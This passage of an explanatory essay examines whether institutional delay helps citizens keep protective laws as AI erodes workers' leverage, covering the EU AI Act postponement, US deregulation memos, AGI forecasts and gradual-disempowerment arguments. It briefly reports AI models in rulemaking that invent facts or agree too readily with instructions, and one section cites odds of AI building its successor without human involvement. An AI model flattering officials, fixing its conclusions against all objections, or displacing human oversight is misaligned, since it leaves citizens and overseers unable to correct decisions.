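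One reason for the postponement was that committees had not finished the technical standards companies would need. Critics thought the delay was dangerous. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) quotes Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, warning that the package would "let loose unsafe AI systems" in the EU.

The EU passed the delay in about eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026, whereas the original act took more than three years. Existing institutions can evidently act quickly when enough powerful people want the same thing. Part of the difference is that changing dates is much simpler than writing a law, but many companies also wanted the delay, and a deadline in August 2026 gave legislators a reason to hurry.

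American states have been slow too. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for developers of the most advanced AI models. The governor negotiated changes, and the state finalised the law in 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, about a year and a half after the legislature passed it. In 2025, Colorado postponed its AI law by five months, before any of it had taken effect.

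People drafting these laws could use chatbots for most of this time. Any hours they saved made little difference, because bargaining took months and companies then received notice before the rules applied. Postponing a protection affects citizens in much the same way as drift, because the industry keeps changing while the law has passed but does not yet apply.

### Where the queue goes

Faster drafting can create a queue at the next step. Suppose OIRA can review 40 rules a month and agencies used to send it 40. If AI lets agencies send 60, then after a year 240 rules are waiting, and a new one has to wait six months. The government can hire more reviewers, give them AI, or let them review each rule less thoroughly.

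In October 2025 the Trump administration sought to save time more simply, with a memo instructing officials to shorten or skip steps. OIRA now has at most 28 days to review most deregulatory actions, and 14 days for repeals of rules that are "facially unlawful" (unlawful as written). DLA Piper (2025) notes that the memo tells agencies to repeal such rules without public comment, under a "good cause" exception. Agencies also no longer need to consult state, local and tribal governments about deregulation that affects them, according to Epstein Becker Green's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation*.

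Even without AI, cutting both reviews to 28 days would reduce the minimum in the earlier illustration from 300 days to 176, and skipping the comment period might shorten a repeal to a few weeks.

The results so far are modest. In December 2025, The Regulatory Review's *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started* found that reviews had been slightly shorter since the memo, but that it was too soon to identify a trend. E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda* reported that agencies were missing the administration's deadlines and that courts had repeatedly blocked its proposals.

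Rushing a rule can delay it if a court then sets it aside. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets courts set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored important evidence. Ascher and Lewis argue that AI increases this risk, since a model may invent facts, misread a long record or agree too readily with its instructions. An agency would have to explain how it chose, instructed and checked the model. Skerry thinks that checking all of the model's work properly could take longer than having experts do it themselves.

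Suppose a careful rule takes 24 months to make and survives in court. A rushed one takes 6 months, but there is an even chance that a court will strike it down 18 months later and the agency will have to start again, this time carefully. The rushed approach takes 27 months on average to produce a lasting rule. A government might still prefer it, because even the unlawful version could be in force for 18 months.

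### Who gains from speed

Citizens and legislatures could gain a lot from the same tools. A tenants' group could use AI to find the one paragraph in a 500-page proposal that affects its members and draft an objection the same day. A legislature with few staff could draft its own tax on AI companies instead of relying on them for the text. This would help most with drift.

But the government decides when to start. It can prepare hundreds of changes privately and publish them all at once, while opponents can respond only after they find out. Arnold & Porter's *New OMB Memorandum Signals Push to Accelerate Deregulatory Actions* (2025) makes this point about the October memo, which did not shorten comment periods but reduced the time people have to prepare for a proposal.

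Even a few weeks can matter when Congress reviews a rule. Major rules normally take effect only after 60 days, which gives Congress time to consider them. In 2026 GAO found that the health department sometimes counted the 60 days from a rule's public display instead of its official publication, which left Congress less time.

Lawsuits are harder to speed up than drafting. Suppose opponents can afford to challenge 50 repeals a year. If the government repeals 100 rules, they can challenge half of them. If AI lets it repeal 1,000, they can challenge only 5 per cent, or 10 per cent if AI also halves the cost of each lawsuit. But if hundreds of repeals relied on the same faulty instructions to the same model, a ruling against one could help opponents defeat the others.

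Drafting laws quickly could help less when a legislature has to vote on them. An AI company could draft a thousand bills, but each would still need a majority to pass. Speed helps most when one official can both write a rule and put it into force.

### Steps that need consent

Steps that a government can't complete alone protect citizens best. A judge can strike down a rule, and a legislature can refuse to pass a bill. A comment period is weaker, since an agency can reject every objection, but it reveals the plan in advance and gives opponents a record to use in court. These steps work because someone who didn't write the rule has the time and authority to object.

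Drafting also provides some incidental protection, because it takes many people and some of them talk to outsiders. ProPublica learned about the Transportation Department's plan partly from six employees. The department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return to office, including more than 100 lawyers. If AI replaced most of the rest, fewer people would be able to warn anybody.

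AI can speed up a step that requires someone's consent without removing the protection it provides. For example, a judge could use AI to search a long record and still decide the case. The danger is that AI will replace the person who might have refused. ProPublica reported that Justin Ubert, a federal transport official, predicted that people would eventually only monitor "AI-to-AI interactions".

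Skerry reports that Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. It is unclear how much the comments influenced the decision. If agencies also use AI to read comments and draft replies, a consultation could take place with hardly any people on either side.

Ascher and Lewis add that even opinionated officials can always change their minds, whereas someone could set up an AI system so that no comment would ever change its conclusion. SweetREX defaulted to elimination, which was a step in that direction, though it was not that rigid. Adding more AI reviewers would not help much if they were all copies of one model.

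Ascher and Lewis think existing law probably requires real human involvement in making a rule. Their analysis, which they call provisional, covers only federal agencies. Congress could also change the law, and a government that controlled Congress could ask it to. If one government's AI systems then wrote the rules, answered the objections and reviewed the result, every step in the table except the compulsory waiting and any lawsuits could be finished in an afternoon.

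## Forecasts and scenarios: would a delay last long enough to matter?

A delay in institutional change helps citizens more if they lose their leverage slowly and can pass protective laws quickly. The speed of lawmaking depends mostly on how long people take to agree. The loss of leverage depends largely on when AI can do most human work, and forecasters' estimates of that date differ by decades.

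### What the forecasters predict

Most forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks, though each forecaster defines it differently. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, asks about a weak and a strong version. The dates below come from its list of AGI questions as it stood in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave odds in May on a narrower event, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026).

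| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak version | One system passes several tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, strong version | One system passes harder tests, including a long conversation with sceptical judges and the assembly of a model car | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
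| AI experts | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Jack Clark | AI builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028 |

Only the institute's definition comes close to "most human work", and it leaves out nurses, builders and soldiers. Its median year of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median panellist gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed by then, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. However, the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

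Clark's odds are only about automating his own industry, AI development. AI that could build better AI might soon learn to do other jobs, but it would still need robots to do the physical ones.

### Capability, adoption and leverage

Employers can take many years to adopt a technology that already works. American cities had electric power stations from the 1880s, but electric motors supplied only about half of factory power by 1920, partly because owners had to rebuild factories to get the full benefit. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) puts the share of American firms using AI at 22 per cent, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier. At that pace, it would take another 13 years for every firm to use AI, and many would still employ most of their staff.

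Workers can lose leverage sooner than AI adoption suggests, because a credible threat to replace them may be enough. People may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives the example of a student deciding whether to learn to code after AI has gone from beating half of human programmers to beating 85 per cent. If enough students give up, the next generation of programmers might be less skilled, and the same AI might beat 95 per cent of them without having improved.

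Workers' leverage could also rise before it falls. If AI does nine tenths of a company's work and people do the last tenth, a strike by those people could still stop everything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified projection in which wages grow at first and then collapse shortly before full automation. In that economy, wages would peak just before workers lost their bargaining power.

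### Leverage against lawmaking

A simple model can compare the two speeds. Suppose that citizens' leverage starts at 1 and halves every h years:

leverage after t years = (1/2)^(t/h)

Suppose also that a law to protect citizens takes R years to pass, and that citizens still need leverage above 0.5 at the end of those years. The law then passes only if R is less than h. The table assumes that R is 8.

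| h (years) | Leverage after 8 years | Does the law pass? | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | No | 3 years ago |
| 10 | 0.57 | Yes | 2 years from now |
| 20 | 0.76 | Yes | 12 years from now |

If leverage halved by the date of Metaculus's stronger forecast, h would be about 6 years. If it halved by 2050, h would be about 24 years. Many ordinary laws would pass within either period. New York's AI safety law took effect about a year and a half after the legislature passed it. A major constitutional change might fit only within the longer period. The Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895, and Americans took 18 years to amend the constitution to allow one.

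The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary. If 0.25 were enough, citizens would have twice as long, and the eight-year law would pass even with h at 5. Even full leverage doesn't guarantee success, as the defeat of California's billionaire tax showed.

R and h also affect each other. A sudden loss of jobs would leave legislators less time to respond but put more pressure on them to act quickly. In March 2020, Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion within two weeks of the president declaring Covid-19 a national emergency. But the package's extra $600 a week for unemployed people ended after four months. Emergency laws can pass quickly partly because legislators expect them to be temporary.

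A law also has to last. Citizens' leverage counts as gone here once it falls below 0.1, which takes about 66 years if h is 20. Let L be the number of years the law holds after that. If L is 10, the law protects people until about year 76, which covers the rest of most adults' lives. Later generations benefit only if the law has by then given citizens something else they can enforce, such as shares in AI companies.

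Workers have already used strikes to win protection from automation. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes how Hollywood screenwriters won limits in 2023 on the use of AI, after nearly five months on strike. American dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment, though they had demanded a total ban on automating cranes, gates and lorries. The screenwriters' agreement ran until May 2026 and the dockworkers' runs until 2030. Each time an agreement ends, the workers need enough leverage to win the same protection again.

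### Gradual disempowerment

The model treats leverage as one number, but people influence society in several ways. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep the economy, culture and the state roughly in line with their interests, partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting companies. People also have influence without trying, because firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed matters more than deliberate action, and that people underrate it because they have never had to live without it.

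On this account, people could lose influence without anybody seizing power. Companies would hand decisions to AI because their competitors did, and governments would do the same to keep up with other states. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing laws mean.

Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people remain well off but control less and less. Suppose an economy's total income grows from 100 to 1,000 while ordinary people's income doubles from 60 to 120. Their share has fallen from 60 to 12 per cent. If they then have to bid against AI companies for land and electricity, they may struggle to afford things they used to buy easily. In the extreme case, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs.

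Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to correct the economy, or culture to correct the state, can create new weaknesses. If a government taxes AI companies and supports everybody who has lost a job, citizens depend on the government for their income while the government no longer depends on them. Companies can also use their profits to influence law and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

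The tobacco example also supports the opposite conclusion, that the links between the economy, culture and the state can spread a correction as well as a harm. Doctors, campaigners, courts and legislators eventually turned opinion and law against the industry, and the share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 12 per cent in 2022. Kulveit and colleagues accept that these links favour neither harm nor correction. Their pessimism depends on AI making people less necessary in all three areas at about the same time, so that none is strong enough to correct the others.

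One proposal is to measure human influence directly, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much popular culture people still create. These figures might show a loss of influence earlier than growth or election turnout would.

### The intelligence curse

In their essay series The Intelligence Curse (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue more narrowly that governments and companies invest in people both because people bring in money and because people can threaten their hold on power. AI would remove the first reason. Parents might still prefer human teachers, for instance, but a government that earned nothing from educated workers would have little reason to pay for schools.

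Drago and Laine expect the effect of AI to be worse than the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to neglect their people. Rulers of oil-rich countries have a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out, and they still need workers to extract it.

They argue that anyone can check whether the curse is taking hold by watching whether AI and other corporate revenue brings ordinary countries closer to the share of state revenue that oil supplies in Norway (about 30 per cent, by their estimate) or Saudi Arabia (75 per cent). Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. But Ireland already gets about 24 per cent of its tax revenue from corporation tax, and it still has free elections and pays for schools. The warning sign would work better alongside a measure of how much the government would lose if people stopped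 working.

A comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea suggests that a government's source of income does not determine how it behaves. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat in power since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which gave Oman's rulers a reason to build a welfare state.

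Drago and Laine doubt that this could protect people from the intelligence curse, because rulers could withdraw their concessions later and AI could make revolt less threatening. They therefore think democracy is probably necessary to avoid the curse. They cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that fairly democratic countries avoided the damage.

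The Intelligence Curse concedes that cultures and institutions have "lots of inertia" but expects incentives to overcome this in the long run. Its historical evidence includes bronze weapons, which only a small elite could afford, and iron weapons, which armed whole infantries and spread power more widely. Such changes took centuries, so they may show which way technology pushes a society, but they can't show whether elections would outlast the need for workers by five years or by a hundred. Drago and Laine expect robotics to hold AI back, which would give citizens more time than the fastest forecasts imply.

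### What elites might undo

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, goes further and describes a scenario in which elites dismantle public education, health care, pensions and unemployment insurance. He argues that once owners no longer needed healthy, skilled workers, they would have no material reason to support these programmes or a basic income. He calls this a tail risk (an unlikely but extreme outcome) and considers its timing unpredictable.

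He also describes how owners might escape taxation. Suppose a family owns a car factory. The family sells cars, pays its workers and buys food and clothing, and the government can tax each transaction. If the family converted the factory to make robots that grew its food, made its clothes and cleaned its house, it would hardly buy or sell anything, so the government would have little to tax.

This example is not fully convincing, because the robots would need chips, metals and spare parts that few families could produce themselves, and a government could still tax the land or the factory. But a small group of owners could trade with one another and avoid most of the ordinary economy, as Carvalho also mentions.

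His argument also has to explain who would repeal the existing laws. Owners with no reason to create a pension may also have no reason to abolish one, and abolition usually takes a vote. They might not bother if they paid little tax, and even if they paid enough to have a motive, they would still have to defeat or mislead voters. Pensioners have so far protected their benefits by voting, though policy drift could still shrink them.

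### Slow diffusion and capable governments

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will transform society quickly. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that many steps separate a more capable model from a change in people's lives. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so governments and organisations can intervene at each of those steps. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would hold even if AI learned to improve itself. In a set of slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and says of labour that "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same."

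If they are right that people will keep most of their economic role, citizens keep their leverage and institutional lag matters much less. If they are right only about the speed, h is large and citizens have time to pass laws. The blogger oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first without resembling those of earlier technologies. Slow diffusion is good evidence that citizens have time, but it does not show how much of their work they will still do in the end.

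*AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (Boix, 2021) gives a more direct reason for confidence in rich democracies. Politicians who want to win elections have to respond when a new technology hurts voters. They might pay for training, regulate the technology or redistribute income, and if this works, voters keep supporting democracy. Boix limits the argument to shocks that are not "too abrupt or large".

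He also expects economic growth to help, because rich people mind higher taxes less as their incomes rise. Of 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, half were in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person, a third were in countries between $2,500 and $5,000, and none were in countries above $10,000.

That record stops in 2007. The V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, classes Hungary as an electoral autocracy from 2018, when its income per person was well above $10,000. More importantly, every rich country in the data still needed its workers. High income may have protected democracy partly because it came from educated people whom governments and employers could not easily replace. If so, an automated country could be just as rich without the same protection.

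Boix considers a related objection, that high income only appears to protect democracy because rich countries used to be more equal. He replies that these countries have nearly eliminated extreme poverty, once a major cause of revolutions and coups. He also cites research finding that inequality does little harm to democracy in highly developed countries. His reply answers the objection about inequality well but does not address the loss of leverage.

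In Boix's own account, the correction could also fail. It works only if politicians remain answerable to voters, and AI owners could use their wealth to prevent that. Boix reports that the richest 0.01 per cent of American households gave between 10 and 15 per cent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, but 40 per cent in 2012.

### Why scenarios give poor dates

A scenario can show that a sequence of events makes sense, but not how likely it is or how fast it would happen. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) reports a simulation in which people irreversibly lose the capacity to govern within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with certain safeguards. These figures come from equations that describe how institutions might decay. Nobody could measure the decay rates in any existing society, so the figures, like the choice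 of 5 or 20 for h, are not forecasts.

The scenarios by Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine, and Carvalho also share much of their evidence. The first two both use oil states as evidence, and all three assume that owners and states treat people well largely because they need them. If that assumption is wrong, all three scenarios are seriously weakened, so their agreement adds less support than agreement among three independent studies would.

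A theory of gradual decline is also hard to test while elections continue, because healthy elections can occur both when voters have real control and in the early stages of disempowerment. Anyone who predicts disempowerment should therefore say in advance what would count against it, such as a legislature imposing a large tax on AI owners over their united opposition and collecting it for several years.

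### A window, a false reassurance or an obstacle

A delay of decades could help citizens or harm them. Perhaps the most hopeful claim is that it would give them time to secure lasting rights. To do so, they would have to recognise the danger while they still had leverage, agree on a law and pass it in time. The law would also have to create protection that did not depend on their labour. The strikes by screenwriters and dockworkers show that some people act early, but both groups won protections that expire.

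A delay might instead reassure people falsely. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that rapid growth and apparent prosperity could hide a loss of influence, and regular elections could have the same effect. But this claim is true only if people would have acted sooner had their institutions visibly failed. American voters in 2026 were already worried about AI but ranked it well below most other issues, so many of them seemed to need a warning less than a stronger reason to act. Visible failure might give them that reason, but it might come too late for them to do anything.

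Delay could also harm citizens by blocking reforms they need. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, argues that AI which replaces labour would make those who already hold power "more effective and entrenched". *The Intelligence Curse* warns that today's power structures could become "permanent and frozen". If that happened, old rules on ownership and taxation would mainly protect people who were already rich. Delay would be harmful overall only if those rules obstructed protective reforms more than they obstructed attacks on citizens' rights.

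All three claims could be true at once, because they can apply to different rules. Citizens benefit from a delay in abolishing elections but may be hurt by a delay in taxing AI owners.

The model explains part of this conflict. Inertia makes a law last longer once it exists (a larger L), but it also makes a new law slower to pass (a larger R). Suppose h is 10 years. An ordinary law that takes 3 years to pass would pass in time, but might last only 5 years after citizens lost their leverage. A constitutional amendment might last 40 years, but if it took 12 years to pass, citizens would have to start at least two years before their leverage began to fall to pass it in time.

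Citizens already have the vote, and institutional inertia protects it. The same inertia slows efforts to win new rights, such as a guaranteed share of AI income. The harder a constitution is to change, the safer existing rights are, but the earlier citizens have to start working for new ones.
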